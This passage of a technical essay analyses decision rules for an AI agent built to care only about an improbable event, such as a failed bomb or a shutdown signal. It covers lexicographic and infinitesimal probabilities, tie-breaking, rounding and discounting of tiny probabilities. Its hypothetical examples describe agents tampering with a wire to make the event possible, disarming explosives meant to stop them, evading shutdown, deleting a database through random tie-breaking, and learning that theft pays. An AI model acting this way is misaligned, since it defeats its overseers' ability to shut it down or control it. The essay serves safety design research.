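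Estimates that are off by 30% would be good enough for many of the agent's choices. Suppose two explanations of X are equally likely, and the agent overestimates one by 30% and underestimates the other by 30%. It then gives the first a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Errors of a factor of 5 in each direction raise this to 0.96, and errors of a factor of 1,000 make the agent practically certain of an explanation that is no more likely than the other. Unlike an agent that has to estimate how often people forge logs, the researchers also knew exactly how their inputs were distributed, and could check the true probabilities by running the language models billions of times.

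## Choosing when the event has probability zero

An agent that gives X a probability of exactly zero may be unable to work out what to do, even though it could with an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Armstrong's 2010 correction uses U(E0), the average utility of the worlds where the bomb fails. If the AI works out beforehand that the bomb cannot fail, this average becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong warned that this might cause errors, depending on how the programmers had implemented the formula.

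If the agent receives a constant payoff C whenever X does not occur, setting ε to zero makes all its actions tie at C, because X contributes nothing to their expected utility. *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) gives an example of such a tie. A chance move leads to a payoff of 1 with probability one, and to a choice between payoffs of 2 and 0 with probability zero. Before the chance move, the plan to take 2 and the plan to take 0 both have an expected payoff of 1, although anyone who reached the choice would take 2.

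Hammond had earlier suggested cutting off every branch with probability zero and considering such a branch only if it comes up. This may suit a single person who can wait until then, but not an agent that cares only about X. That agent has to prepare for X before it happens, and Hammond's approach would cut off the only branch where its actions matter.

### Why limits are not enough

The agent has a definite ranking of its actions for every positive ε, so perhaps it should do whatever it would do as ε shrinks towards zero. But its beliefs can approach that limit in many ways. For example, suppose noise in the wire or a saboteur can make the bomb fail, and consider two sequences of beliefs, indexed by n = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

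| | Probability of noise | Probability of a saboteur | Probability of noise, given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 1/n | 1/n² | n/(n + 1), which tends to 1 |
| Second sequence | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0 |

Action a pays 1 if noise causes X and 0 if a saboteur does, while action b pays 0 if noise causes X and 2 if a saboteur does. An agent with beliefs from the first sequence prefers a when n is above 2, and an agent with beliefs from the second always prefers b. Yet when n is a million, the two agents' probabilities for any event differ by less than one in a million. In the limit, both are certain of the ordinary world, and no one could tell from those beliefs alone which sequence each agent had followed.

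Other sequences give other answers. With probabilities of 0.7/n and 0.3/n, the probability of noise given X is always 0.7. A sequence that alternates between the two rows of the table never converges to an answer.

The game theorist Roger Myerson therefore took limits of the conditional probabilities themselves. This preserves the information the agent needs, but someone still has to choose the sequence of probability distributions used to take the limit.

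### Starting from conditional probability

Textbooks usually begin with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones as ratios. Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the opposite approach to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, and credits the usual rules mainly to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

1. Given an event U, the probability of U is 1.
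2. Given U, the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up.
3. If V is part of W and W is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | W) × P(W | U).

When P(W | U) is positive, dividing by it in the third rule gives the usual ratio formula for P(V | W). When it is zero, the rule becomes zero equals P(V | W) times zero, which holds for any value of P(V | W). So an agent can assign X probability zero and still assign noise probability 0.7 given X. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, interprets this as the state of mind of someone who believes that X cannot occur but has beliefs ready in case it does.

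Such beliefs must still be consistent with one another. Suppose the bomb could also fail because of a software bug. Given X, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to noise, 0.3 to a saboteur and 0.2 to a bug. If it then rules out a bug, it must raise the probability of noise to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

This is enough to make Armstrong's correction work. With a probability of 0.7 for noise and 0.3 for a saboteur, U(E0) is 0.7 if the agent takes action a and 0.6 if it takes action b. The correction gives the ordinary world these same expected utilities, so an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers a, even though it is certain that X will not happen.

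Conditional probabilities are less help to an agent with a constant payoff. They tell it what to do once X has happened, but until then every action is still worth C. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, point out that Myerson's version of the approach does not guarantee admissibility, which means never choosing an option that is no better than another in any state and worse in at least one. The agent could choose an action that yields 0 inside X over one that yields 1 there. Its designers could tell it to rank actions by u(a) directly, but it would then be following a different rule from expected utility.

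### Infinitesimal probabilities

Another remedy keeps the ratio but allows probabilities to be infinitesimal. A positive infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number fits that description, but mathematicians can extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals and still add, multiply and divide as before.

If ε is an infinitesimal, the formula ε × u(a) + (1 − ε) × C works unchanged. If noise has probability 0.7ε and a saboteur has probability 0.3ε, the probability of noise given X is 0.7ε/ε = 0.7. Action a is worth 0.1ε more than action b, and 0.1ε is positive, so the agent chooses a.

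There are several number systems of this kind. The best known, the hyperreals, can be built from a measure that gives every set of whole numbers a size of either 0 or 1. Either the odd numbers or the even numbers must then have size 1, and the other set size 0. Hammond finds this too strange for a theory of decisions. He starts instead from the smallest system that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal, because an agent needs to add, multiply and divide its probabilities but has no obvious use for anything more. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) shows that any complete set of preferences that meets its standard of coherence can be represented by utilities in some ordered number system that extends the reals.

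### Several distributions in order of priority

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's own remedy, the lexicographic probability system (LPS), needs only ordinary numbers. An LPS is an ordered list of probability distributions over the same states. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility under the first distribution. If acts tie, it compares them under the second distribution, then the third, and so on, much as the order of words in a dictionary depends on their second letters only when their first letters match.

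In the bomb example, the agent's list could have two distributions.

| | Ordinary world | X, caused by noise | X, caused by a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Payoff of a | C | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff of b | C | 0 | 2 |

Under the first distribution, both acts are worth C. Under the second, a is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and b is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent chooses a. It would make the same choice for any positive ε divided in the same proportions. It would switch to b if b were worth more than 7/3 when a saboteur caused X.

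Blume and colleagues illustrate the idea with a die. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The first bet is better if v is above 1, and the second is better if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie on the faces, but the second is still better because only it pays on an edge, so no value of v makes the bettor indifferent.

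Ordinary expected utility theory rules this out with its Archimedean axiom. If x is better than y and y is better than z, the axiom requires a gamble between x and z to be better than y when the chance of z is small enough, and worse than y when the chance of x is small enough. Now let x be the dollar bet on face 2 or any edge, y the dollar bet on face 1, and z nothing. A gamble that gives x with probability 0.999999 and z otherwise is worth 0.999999/6 under the first distribution, which is less than the 1/6 for y. The gamble is also worse than y for any other positive chance of z, so these preferences violate the axiom.

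Blume and colleagues weaken this axiom so that it applies only to acts that differ in a single state. They keep the other main axioms, so preferences are still complete and transitive, and mixing two acts with the same third act still does not reverse the preference between them. They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some utility function and some LPS represent its preferences. The LPS never needs more distributions than there are states.

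An LPS can still give a state probability zero in every distribution, as the bettor's two distributions above do for the die landing on a corner. Blume and colleagues rule this out by requiring the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, which forces each state to have positive probability in at least one distribution. For the die, they add a third distribution that gives each of the eight corners probability 1/8.

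A lexicographic probability system (LPS) guarantees admissibility if every state has positive probability under at least one of its distributions. Suppose act a is at least as good as act b in every state and better in state s. Then a has at least as high an expected value as b under every distribution, and a higher one under the first distribution that gives s positive probability. The agent therefore prefers a, because an LPS ranks two acts by the first distribution under which their expected values differ. A single distribution can guarantee admissibility only by giving every state positive probability, which forces the agent to trade off X against the ordinary world. With an LPS, the agent can be certain of the ordinary world and still reject an act that does worse in some state of X and better in none.

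To condition an LPS on an event, the agent discards every distribution that gives the event probability zero and conditions the others in the usual way. If the agent in the table learns that X has happened, it discards the first distribution and acts on the second. If it learns only that there is no saboteur, it keeps both, but the second now gives noise probability one, so a beats b by 1 to 0. If it learns only that there is no noise, b beats a by 2 to 0. Blume and colleagues prove that the conditioned list represents the agent's preferences between acts that differ only within the event.

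### When the remedies agree

With a finite number of states, the three remedies almost coincide. Hammond shows that systems of conditional probabilities defined for every possible event are equivalent to those LPSs in which no state has positive probability in more than one distribution. The list in the table is of this kind. To find a probability given some event, the agent uses the first distribution in which the event has positive probability. Halpern describes how to go the other way:

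1. Find the smallest set of states with probability 1, and use its probabilities as the first distribution.
2. Suppose that none of those states occurs.
3. Find the smallest set with probability 1 on that supposition, use its probabilities as the second distribution, and continue in the same way.

A single distribution with infinitesimal probabilities can give the same ranking as any LPS on a finite set of states, even one whose distributions overlap. For example, an LPS of three distributions ranks all real-valued payoffs the same way as one distribution that mixes them with weights 1 − δ − δ², δ and δ², where δ is an infinitesimal. Halpern proves that the choice of δ does not affect the ranking, and that every distribution with infinitesimal probabilities on a finite set of states has an equivalent LPS.

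Overlapping distributions can make one state more likely than another by less than any positive real number. In Halpern's example, the first distribution gives each of two states a probability of one half, and the second gives state 1 a probability of one. The agent prefers $1 in state 1 to $1 in state 2, but prefers $1.01 in state 2 to either. Conditional probabilities cannot represent such a small difference because they are real numbers, so the two states must be either equally likely or separated by a positive real number.

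*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten, 2016) proves that every infinitesimal probability function of the type it studies is infinitesimally close to some system of conditional probabilities, and vice versa. Brickhill and Horsten conclude that the approaches are "in a good sense interchangeable", though they grant that infinitesimals allow finer comparisons. Halpern had objected to a similar conclusion by the philosopher Vann McGee, because an infinitesimal difference can decide a choice. This objection is serious for an agent with a constant payoff and an infinitesimal ε, since all the differences between its actions are infinitesimal.

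The remedies differ more when there are infinitely many states. Suppose somebody picks a whole number at random and every number is equally likely. Infinitesimals can describe this by giving each number the same infinitesimal probability, but an LPS cannot, because one of its distributions would have to give every number the same positive real probability, and enough of those would add up to more than 1. An agent with a finite memory can tell only finitely many states apart, so its designers can probably ignore this case.

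The agent will plan for a normal world only if X is independent of other facts, so the designers need to consider what independence means when probabilities can be infinitesimal. Blume and colleagues compare three definitions of independence that are equivalent for ordinary probabilities but not for infinitesimal ones. The weakest requires only that the probability of two things happening together differ by no more than an infinitesimal from the product of their separate probabilities. As Halpern notes, this always holds when one of the two has an infinitesimal probability. X would therefore count as independent of sabotage even if sabotage were certain given X. The designers need a stronger condition, such as requiring every other fact to have nearly the same probability given X as it has unconditionally.

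### Where the second distribution comes from

An LPS specifies how the agent should use its second distribution, but not which probabilities that distribution should contain. Blume and colleagues' theorem derives the distributions from preferences the agent already has. That is useful for describing an agent, but it would be circular for designers, who need the distributions to decide what the agent should prefer.

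Evidence from the ordinary world doesn't determine the agent's probabilities given X either. The bound on errors inside X, 2η/ε, grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so two agents who agree perfectly about the ordinary world can disagree completely about X. The agent updates its second distribution when it learns evidence that is more likely under one cause of X than another, but it has to start with some set of weights, and it can't test them unless X happens.

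Knowing the probabilities for every component of a system may not be enough to compare its possible failures. Hammond gives an example with two chance moves in a row, each with one outcome of probability 1 and another of probability 0. In the case of the bomb, the first move could be a wire that carries the signal with probability 1, and the second a detonator that works with probability 1 once the signal arrives. The engineers have then specified every probability at each stage, but if they learn that either the wire or the detonator failed, the probability that it was the wire could be anything from 0 to 1. They would have to judge separately which failure is more likely.

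Even for a given set of preferences, the second distribution is not unique. Mixing some of the first distribution into the second leaves every choice unchanged, as Lee (2012) points out in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*. In the bomb example, the second distribution could be 0.5 for the ordinary world, 0.35 for noise and 0.15 for a saboteur. Action a would then be worth 0.5C + 0.35 and b would be worth 0.5C + 0.30, so the agent would still prefer a. But reading these numbers as the agent's beliefs given X would wrongly imply that it expected the bomb to work half the time when the bomb had failed. Conditioning the second distribution on X removes the mixture and recovers 0.7 for noise and 0.3 for a saboteur.

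Designers who cannot settle on one second distribution might give the agent several. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) connects LPSs with theories of imprecise probability, which do not require an agent to assign exact probabilities. For problems with two states, and with an additional axiom, it represents a cautious choice rule by a set of lexicographic choice rules. The drawback is that the agent may have no firm preference when different distributions favor different options. In the bomb example, this happens as soon as the probability of noise is above 2/3 under some distributions and below it under others.

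### When an action makes the event possible

The second distribution matters only if no available action gives X a positive real probability. Blume and colleagues assume that the agent's choice does not affect which state occurs. To see what happens without this assumption, let each action have its own list of distributions. If an action makes X happen with a real probability r, its value under the first distribution is

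r × u(a) + (1 − r) × C = C + r × (u(a) − C).

An action that leaves X in the second distribution is worth exactly C at the first level. So if u(a) is greater than C, the agent prefers the action that makes X possible, however small r is and however much better the other action would be if X happened.

Suppose C is 4. The agent can prepare carefully for X, which yields 10 if X happens but leaves the probability of X at zero. Or it can tamper with the wire, which has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing X and yields only 4.01 if X happens.

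| | Value if X is otherwise impossible (first distribution) | Value if X has a probability of 10^-9 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare carefully | 4 | 4 + 6 × 10^-9 |
| Tamper with the wire | 4 + 10^-14 | about 4 + 10^-11 |

If X already has a probability of one in a billion, the agent prepares for it. If X is impossible unless the agent tampers, it tampers, because the first distribution is enough to settle the choice and the agent never uses the second.

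As with the shutdown button, the size of C now determines whether the agent tries to make X more or less likely. If C were 20, the agent would accept any loss inside X to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance that X happens. Side payoffs also take priority over what happens inside X, because they too enter at the first level.

Armstrong's correction makes the ordinary world worth as much on average as X, so the agent has no incentive to make X more likely for its own sake. The agent could still gain by choosing which worlds X happens in, as with the infinite improbability drive.

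With a constant payoff, the designers would have to be certain that no action gives X any real probability. Even a slight doubt is enough to cause trouble, because if the agent assigns a one-in-a-trillion probability to a theory of physics on which tampering works, that probability belongs in the first distribution.

### When the agent is certain of its own action

An action available to the agent can also be a null event. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates each action by conditioning on taking it. If the agent and its surroundings are deterministic and it has an accurate description of both, every action it will not take has probability zero, so the agent can evaluate only the action it will take.

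*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the five-and-ten problem to explain the difficulty. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the value of taking the $10 is zero divided by zero.

Replacing probabilities with logical proofs can make matters worse. Suppose the agent knows its own program and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

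1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement.

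So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would be worth nothing. More thinking does not correct the error, since the proof is valid. An agent that tries short proofs first and accepts the first one it finds about the value of both actions would take the $10 in this simple case. But if its surroundings are harder to predict, the misleading proof may be the shortest.

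Adding a little uncertainty makes it possible to calculate the ratio, but the answer may still not be sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. The agent reasons that if it takes the better action, it must be damaged and will pay a large sum to be reset. If the choice is between $5 and $10 and the reset costs $8, the agent values taking the $10 at only $2, so it takes the $5.

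An agent with an LPS can make the same mistake. Suppose its first distribution puts all probability on taking the $5, and its second puts all probability on taking the $10 with damaged circuits. Every conditional probability now has a value, but the agent still takes the $5, so it never finds out that it was wrong about the $10.

In causal decision theory, an agent avoids dividing by zero by supposing that something outside the model sets its action. Causal indifference treats a shutdown request the same way. Soares and Fallenstein object that this requires a model in which the action is a single, separate item. A real agent's action arises from many transistors, and it is unclear where the action begins and ends. If one option takes so much computation that the machine overheats, a model that leaves out the transistors may not predict the overheating.

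Another approach, known as epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally choose an action at random from all those available. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem often enough will then sometimes take the $10 and learn what it is worth. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and keep its false beliefs about what happens when it isn't exploring. To prevent this, *Embedded Agency* suggests a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of its next one.

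Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who would never steal. A theft caused by random exploration may go well for the agent, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or sees no point in punishing a single lapse. An agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it made stealing its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

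## Ties, rounding and small competing payoffs

When ε is 10^-100, an agent whose payoff is constant in the ordinary world prefers its best action to the runner-up by about 10^-100 of a unit. This difference is enough to determine its choice if nothing else affects the calculation. But a small penalty for using resources, a rounding error or a rule for ignoring small numbers can override it, and the agent then pursues something its designers didn't choose.

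### How small a side payoff has to be

Suppose action a is better than action b by D inside X, but b earns a side payoff in the ordinary world that is larger by δ. By choosing a, the agent gains εD and loses (1 − ε)δ. It therefore chooses a only if

εD > (1 − ε)δ,

which for small ε means that D has to be greater than about δ/ε.

| ε | δ | Difference inside X needed to outweigh δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10^-6 | about 10^-4 |
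| 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 1,000 |
| 10^-100 | 10^-60 | 10^40 |

If payoffs inside X range from 0 to 10, they can't differ by 1,000 or 10^40, so X has no influence on the agent in the last two rows. X can matter only if δ is below about 10ε, which is 0.1 when X has a probability of 1 in 100 and 10^-99 when it has a probability of 10^-100.

A small penalty for acting can therefore make the agent do nothing. Suppose its designers subtract a millionth of a unit for each minute of computing, to save electricity. With ε at one in a billion, even a perfect plan for X is worth at most 10^-8 to the agent, so it doesn't make one. Similarly, if training has left it with a reward of a ten-millionth of a unit for agreeing with its user, it will agree even when disagreeing would be best inside X.

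Designers can avoid this by applying the charge only inside X, as they do with the concert robot's fines when its whole reward depends on a human check. The charge is then multiplied by the same tiny probability as the other payoffs inside X, so the agent weighs a millionth of a unit against ten. This doesn't help with side payoffs that nobody knows about, which can matter even when they are very unlikely. A one in 10^60 chance that an overlooked line of code gives a whole unit for sitting still is worth as much as a certain payoff of 10^-60.

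A deliberate side payoff large enough to stop the agent from betting everything it owns on X for a small gain would also give it a reason to disarm the bomb. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit to the agent inside X, and the designers also pay it w units for each dollar it keeps in the ordinary world. If the bomb would destroy all its wealth, and disarming the bomb costs 1% of that wealth inside X, the agent leaves the bomb alone only if w is below about ε/100. But with w that low, the agent will still stake everything it owns on X for a gain of just over 1%.

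### When the ordinary world comes first

An agent with an LPS uses the second distribution only to break ties in the first, so the threshold becomes infinite. If X appears only in the second distribution, any side payoff in the first decides the choice, however large D is. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes an investor with equally strict priorities, who minimises the probability of ruin and considers expected wealth only when two investments are equally likely to end in ruin. Such an investor would give up a thousandfold increase in expected wealth to make ruin less likely by one in a trillion.

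This order makes sense if the first goal is the more important one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give an example of an agent that puts safety first. At one point on its map, it gives up a large reward because the other direction is safer. At another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes for the reward. Shakerinava and colleagues add that strict priorities suit only goals that nobody should trade off against each other. The agent with an LPS wrongly puts the trifles first and the goal its designers intended second.

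Designers can reverse the order, so that the agent ranks its actions by u(a), their average payoff inside X, and considers side payoffs only to break ties. A small loss from acting would then no longer stop it from preparing for X, but it would accept any loss outside X for the slightest gain in u(a). Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a similar ordering, giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over an AI's other tasks so that no amount of success at a task can justify evading shutdown.

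### When every action ties

Sometimes the actions are equally good inside X as well. This happens to an AI that answers questions if the automatic scorer gives every answer the same mark. As Benavoli and colleagues note, under standard theory an agent may choose any act that maximises expected utility. If all acts tie, the agent's choice therefore depends entirely on how its program handles ties.

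An agent can break ties at random. The learning algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) eliminates actions by comparing them on several goals in order of priority, then picks among those that remain with equal probability. This is harmless if only good actions remain. But if all actions tie at every step, and one of 100 available commands deletes a database, the agent has a 1% chance of running that command at each step and will almost certainly run it within 1,000 steps. The risk also depends on how the programmers listed the actions. If five of the 100 commands delete the database, the risk at each step is five times as high.

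A default action is more predictable. *Let it Cook* (2026) trains agents to wait when waiting does not make them worse at their task. The agent estimates its future task reward and its future reward for waiting separately, and uses the second estimate to choose among actions that are about equally good for the task. Waiting is a good default for an AI that answers questions, but not for one driving a car at speed. Programmers may also set a default without noticing. Many standard functions for finding the largest number in a list return the first one if several tie for largest, so an agent built on them always takes whichever of the tied actions comes first on its list.

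A second goal, such as following its user's instructions, gives the agent something useful to do. But when all its options tie on the first goal, the agent acts on the second goal alone, and any danger in that goal returns. Suppose disarming the explosives doesn't lower Papey's payoff inside X, and its second goal is to make paperclips in the ordinary world. It will disarm them, because it can't make paperclips after an explosion. If it had a default of leaving the explosives alone instead of a second goal, it wouldn't disarm them. So a default is safer wherever inactivity does no harm. An agent that has to keep working needs a second goal that gives it no reason to interfere with its own shutdown.

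### Near-ties

A second goal that only breaks exact ties will rarely affect the choice, because an agent's estimates almost always differ in some decimal place. Programmers therefore often add a tolerance. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the best action scores 0 on the first goal and the tolerance is 0.3, so every action that scores at least −0.3 remains eligible. Two actions qualify, and the agent uses the next goal to choose between them. A tolerance also keeps small estimation errors from eliminating the right action, which is why *Let it Cook* uses one.

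Choosing the size of the tolerance is difficult. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method learns the right behaviour if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. Designers generally can't know that gap in advance. With a larger tolerance τ, the agent may in the long run fall short of the best possible result on its first goal by up to τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later step. If γ is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.01, the shortfall can be as large as 1. *LPPG-RL* (2025) objects that some methods of this kind need repeated tuning, because their thresholds have to suit the scale of the rewards.

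For an agent that cares only about X, that scale is ε. If its payoffs inside X range from 0 to 10 and ε is 10^-100, the expected utilities of all its actions lie within 10^-99 of one another. Any tolerance a programmer would think of treats them all as tied, so the second goal alone determines the choice. The programmer has to apply the tolerance to u(a) instead, because differences in u(a) are not multiplied by ε.

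Even then, an option the agent never takes can change its choice. Suppose three actions are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 inside X, the tolerance is 0.3, and the actions rank in the opposite order on the second goal. With all three available, only the first two are within 0.3 of the best, and the agent takes the one worth 0.8. If the action worth 1.0 becomes unavailable, the one worth 0.6 is within 0.3 of the new best, and the agent takes it.

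### Computer arithmetic

Rounding in computers also creates ties. Computers usually store fractions to a limited number of significant digits, about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision. Writing out 1 + 10^-100 takes about a hundred digits, so in double precision the sum is rounded to exactly 1.

In the bomb example, ignoring the explosives was worth 10 inside X, disarming them was worth 9, and the constant was 4. The two actions have expected utilities of 4 + 6ε and 4 + 5ε, which a computer may round to the same number.

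| Number format | A value of ε at which both actions come out as exactly 4 |
|---|---|
| bfloat16, common in training neural networks | 1/1,000 |
| Single precision | 10^-9 |
| Double precision | 10^-17 |

The size of the constant matters here, although it makes no difference in theory. If C is zero, the two actions are worth 10ε and 9ε. These values stay distinct in double precision even when ε is 10^-100, because it can store positive numbers as small as about 5 × 10^-324. Single precision can't store positive numbers much below 10^-45, so 10^-100 becomes zero and the actions tie again.

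Rounding can also favour one action over another. In double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in that order gives exactly 1, but adding 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999. Suppose these are the probabilities of three groups of ordinary worlds, and the program adds them in a different order for each action before multiplying by 4. One action then gets an accidental side payoff of about 4 × 10^-16. If ε is 10^-100, the other action would have to be better by about 4 × 10^84 inside X to make up for this.

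The solution is to calculate u(a), or E[u | X, a], directly. The program then compares 10 with 9. It never multiplies by ε or adds C, so rounding can't erase the difference. The calculation also leaves out the ordinary world, including every side payoff there.

The program may still need ratios between tiny probabilities if X has several possible causes. Suppose noise causes X with probability 7 × 10^-101 and a saboteur does with probability 3 × 10^-101. Single precision rounds both to zero, so the probability of noise given X becomes zero divided by zero. Programmers avoid this by storing logarithms. The base-10 logarithms here are about −100.15 and −100.52, which any common format can hold reasonably well. They differ by 0.37, so noise is 10^0.37, or about 2.3, times as likely as a saboteur. This gives the correct probability of noise given X, 0.7.

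### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers recommend treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for this as an answer to Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n, where n is the number of flips. The expected winnings are infinite, but few people would pay much to play. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that a substantial number of theories now take this approach because it seems to solve many problems at once.

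Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports several proposed thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the probability that a man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, though Monton thinks each person may choose their own. An erasure event with a probability of one in a hundred is above both thresholds, but an X with a probability of 10^-100 is far below them.

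Kosonen calls the simplest version of discounting small probabilities Naive Discounting. It removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The objection is that it treats a tiny chance of winning a million dollars, with nothing to lose, as no better than no chance at all. An agent that cares only about X faces this kind of choice all the time, and all its actions tie once it has removed X.

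Lexical Discounting repairs this by using the full expected utilities to break ties. The agent then compares 4 + 6ε with 4 + 5ε and chooses correctly, as long as its payoff in the ordinary world is exactly the same under both options. If the options also differed in a side payoff, in an outcome the agent has not removed, that difference would take priority, as with an LPS. Kosonen also gives an example, with a threshold of 0.03, in which the rule prefers an option that is never better and sometimes worse.

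| Probability of each state | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The rule removes the $100 prize from both options because its probability is only 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. After rescaling the remaining probabilities, A is worth 10 × 0.50/0.99, or about $5.05, and B is worth 10 × 0.49/0.98, or $5. The rule therefore ranks A above B, though B pays at least as much in every state. An agent whose payoff is always C avoids this problem, because the outcomes that remain are always worth C. More complex versions of the rule also avoid it, but Kosonen shows that a series of trades can still exploit agents that follow them.

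The agent can avoid the paralysis more simply by conditioning on X before it ignores any small probabilities. Suppose it ignores probabilities below one in 2 quadrillion, and a meteorite could also cause X, with probability 10^-120.

| | True probability | Ignore first, then condition on X | Condition on X first, then ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X, caused by noise | 7 × 10^-101 | undefined | 0.7 |
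| X, caused by a saboteur | 3 × 10^-101 | undefined | 0.3 |
| X, caused by a meteorite | 10^-120 | undefined | 0 |

An agent that ignores tiny probabilities before conditioning on X discards X itself, so it has nothing left to condition on. If it conditions on X first, it plans for noise and saboteurs but disregards the meteorite, which has a probability of only 10^-20 even if X happens.

The agent still has to decide what counts as one outcome. When noise overwrites a signal with 100 random binary digits, each possible code has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31, so a threshold applied to individual codes would exclude them all. Kosonen suggests grouping outcomes that are equally good. The codes that leave the second AI switched off then count as one outcome with a probability of almost 1, and the agent ignores only the code that would start it. If that code arrives anyway, the agent has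 to condition on this evidence before it applies the threshold again, or it will rule out the only world left to plan for.

Even after conditioning, a very low threshold gives little protection against reckless gambles inside X. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in return for a 0.1% reduction in the chance that the ticket works. Someone who values every year equally and uses Monton's threshold would accept about 35,000 of these trades before the threshold stopped them, and would then be practically certain to die at once.

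### The anti-Pascaline rule

The agent in Armstrong's blog post *Anti-Pascaline agent* limits extreme payoffs instead of removing improbable events. Let t be the cut-off probability, which Armstrong calls ε. For each policy, the agent finds the payoff that the policy has at most a probability t of reaching or exceeding, and lowers any higher payoff to that level. It raises the lowest payoffs in a similar way, then chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff.

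With t at one in a million and ε at one in a billion, this rule leaves the agent unable to choose in the bomb example. The payoffs of 10 and 9 if X occurs are both too improbable to count, so the agent lowers them to 4, the constant it gets everywhere else. If it instead applies the rule to its probabilities given X, it keeps both payoffs and ignores the explosives as intended.

Armstrong illustrates the rule with coupons that pay 1 unit with a small probability. Each costs t² units, a negligible amount that only breaks ties in favour of not buying. The agent refuses a single coupon that pays with probability 0.75t. If it expects two such offers, it buys both, because the probability that at least one pays is about 1.5t. It also plans to refuse a coupon that pays with probability 1.5t if it has only a 50% chance of being offered one, because the overall probability of a payment is then 0.75t.

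The rule therefore applies to whole policies rather than single decisions, which matters if X has many chances to happen. Suppose X has a probability of one in a billion on each of 10,000 days. The total probability is about one in 100,000, so an agent with a cut-off of one in a million prepares for X. If the agent delegates each day to a subagent that applies the same cut-off to that day alone, none of the subagents will prepare. The agent would have to give them a lower cut-off. In the example with the uncertain offer, it would have to give them a higher one.

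A commenter on the post warns against judging decisions one at a time. A self-driving car that ignores any risk below one in 10,000 will overtake into oncoming traffic, and after about 10,000 such manoeuvres it will probably have had a terrible crash.

Another commenter objects to the whole approach and says the agent's designers should correct its utility function instead. If an outcome is worth 4/t, and the agent refuses to give up 1 unit for a probability t/2 of getting it, although the expected gain is 2, the commenter concludes that the outcome isn't really worth 4/t to the designers. Armstrong replies that people don't have a ready-made utility function and their values are much more tentative in extreme cases than in everyday ones. But the bomb example has no extreme payoffs to limit, so the rule achieves nothing there if the agent conditions on X first, and paralyses the agent if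 it doesn't.

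## Games in which only another player's mistake matters

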